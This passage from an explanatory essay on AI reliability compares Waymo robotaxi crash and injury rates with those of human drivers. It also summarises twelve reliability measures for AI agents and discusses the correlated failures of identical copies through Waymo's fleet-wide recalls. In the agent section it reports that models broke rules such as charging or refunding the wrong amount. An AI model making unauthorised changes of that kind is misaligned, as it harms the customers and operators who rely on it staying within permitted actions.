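| | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| 50 million (IIHS analysis) | Worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The injury rates differ between the analyses partly because Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that human drivers don't report, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The reductions are nearly the same, which is good evidence that they don't depend on one choice of method. But they vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but that figure comes from two crashes.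 About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same places were involved in one about every 45 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average about one over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time. The rule of three excludes only rates higher than one per 17 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo now has more than five times as many miles and still thinks it has too few for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

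A human standard also depends on which humans are chosen. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a robotaxi safe. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its report on the study. One stricter comparison uses people who drive newer cars, which have better safety features. An insurance-claims study cited by Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Nobody has a good figure for how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so a crash rate for such drivers is much harder to calculate.

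Waymo's service is an assembly of sensors, maps, driving software and people. A car can contact a human agent for advice in unusual situations, so the crash record reflects the whole arrangement, not just the software. The crash figures show that a system with fallible parts can do a dangerous job better than people, but not how much dividing the software into components contributed, or whether a single network trained end to end would have done as well. The job is also only driving, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data used only urban roads mapped in advance.

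Waiting for a flawless driver would also do harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that introducing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years until they were much safer.

### Twelve measures of an agent

Crashes are easy to count, but a general agent can go wrong in many more ways. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures, in four groups:

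- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same. For outcomes, a task on which the agent succeeds in a share *p* of runs scores (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data arrive in a different format, or when somebody rewords the instructions.
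- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence in its work matches its results, and whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to a booking, and how serious the violations are.

The overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

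They found that reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy, and unevenly. The gain was moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on general-assistant tasks that involved web browsing and files. Models coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better at judging their overall chance of success. On the general-assistant tasks, however, they were no better at telling which particular answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. Newer models also broke fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

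The overall score rose slowly partly because it includes measures of coping with failing tools and changed formats, on which most models already scored near the maximum. A high score also doesn't mean that an agent succeeds often, since one that failed every task would be perfectly consistent. The lack of progress in recognising wrong answers matters more in practice. Suppose the financial assistant gets one report in ten wrong. If it could flag the faulty ones, a person would need to check only a tenth of the reports instead of all of them.

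Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person could review the code before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant, but it should not issue refunds on its own.

### Many situations, many copies

A sceptic can accept that a general AI will make some errors and still argue that its error rate must be lower than a human's. The system would face far more kinds of situations and do far more work than any one person, and its copies would all have the same faults.

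When a system takes over work that people already do, the amount of work matters little by itself. If accountants get 1% of ten million reports wrong, and a system that replaces them also gets 1% wrong, clients receive 100,000 faulty reports either way. The total grows if reports become so cheap that people order many more, but a lower error rate can offset this growth. At the injury rates in Waymo's analysis, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries increased.

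Identical copies are a more serious problem, because they can all fail at once. Suppose one pharmacist at each of 1,000 hospitals makes a serious dosing error on one day in 100, independently of the others. About ten hospitals have an error on a typical day, and practically never more than 30. Now suppose all the hospitals use copies of one program, which makes such an error at every hospital on the same one day in 100. The average is still ten errors a day, but 1,000 happen on one day and none on the other 99. Specialists who could treat ten poisoned patients might be unable to treat 1,000.

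Waymo's robotaxis show how one fault can affect nearly a whole fleet. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, almost its entire US fleet, after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026). Every recalled car had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November California barred Waymo from its freeways over such incidents, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says that Waymo then issued another recall for closed freeway lanes but was still working on the remedy. No collisions or injuries were reported from those incidents.

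Drexler saw an advantage in identical copies, because developers can correct all of them as soon as one goes wrong. But if the correction doesn't work, every copy keeps the same fault. Waymo's cars had been passing school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company finished updating its whole fleet of thousands of cars in November 2025. NHTSA has since opened an investigation into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents it is examining happened afterwards, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

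A general system's reliability is harder to establish because the system faces more varied situations. Even within driving, the crash comparisons cover ordinary streets and exclude freeways, so a good record there gave no assurance about freeway construction zones. A system that did 1,000 kinds of job would need evidence for each. To show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 for every kind, testers would need 3,000 trials of each without a failure, or three million altogether. Measuring the average failure rate over all the jobs would take far fewer trials, but the average could hide a job that the system nearly always got wrong. Testers also can't run trials of a job that nobody has thought of yet.

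The sceptic's reply is therefore strongest where a single failure can kill many people, where copies of a system can fail together and make the damage worse, or where an action takes effect before anyone can check it. Examples include flying aircraft, running a power grid and setting drug doses for a whole health service. Even there, the reply justifies requiring a failure rate much lower than a person's, but not zero, which aviation doesn't require either. The reply is weak for drafts, searches and calculations that somebody will check. It is also weak where failures happen separately, each does limited harm, and the system has a better record than the people it replaces.

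How reliable the financial assistant has to be depends on how it is used. If it misreads a company's loss as a profit in a report for one client, and the client checks the figures against the filing, the client loses about an hour. If a thousand investment funds trade automatically on the output of identical copies, the same mistake could move the company's share price before anyone opens the filing.
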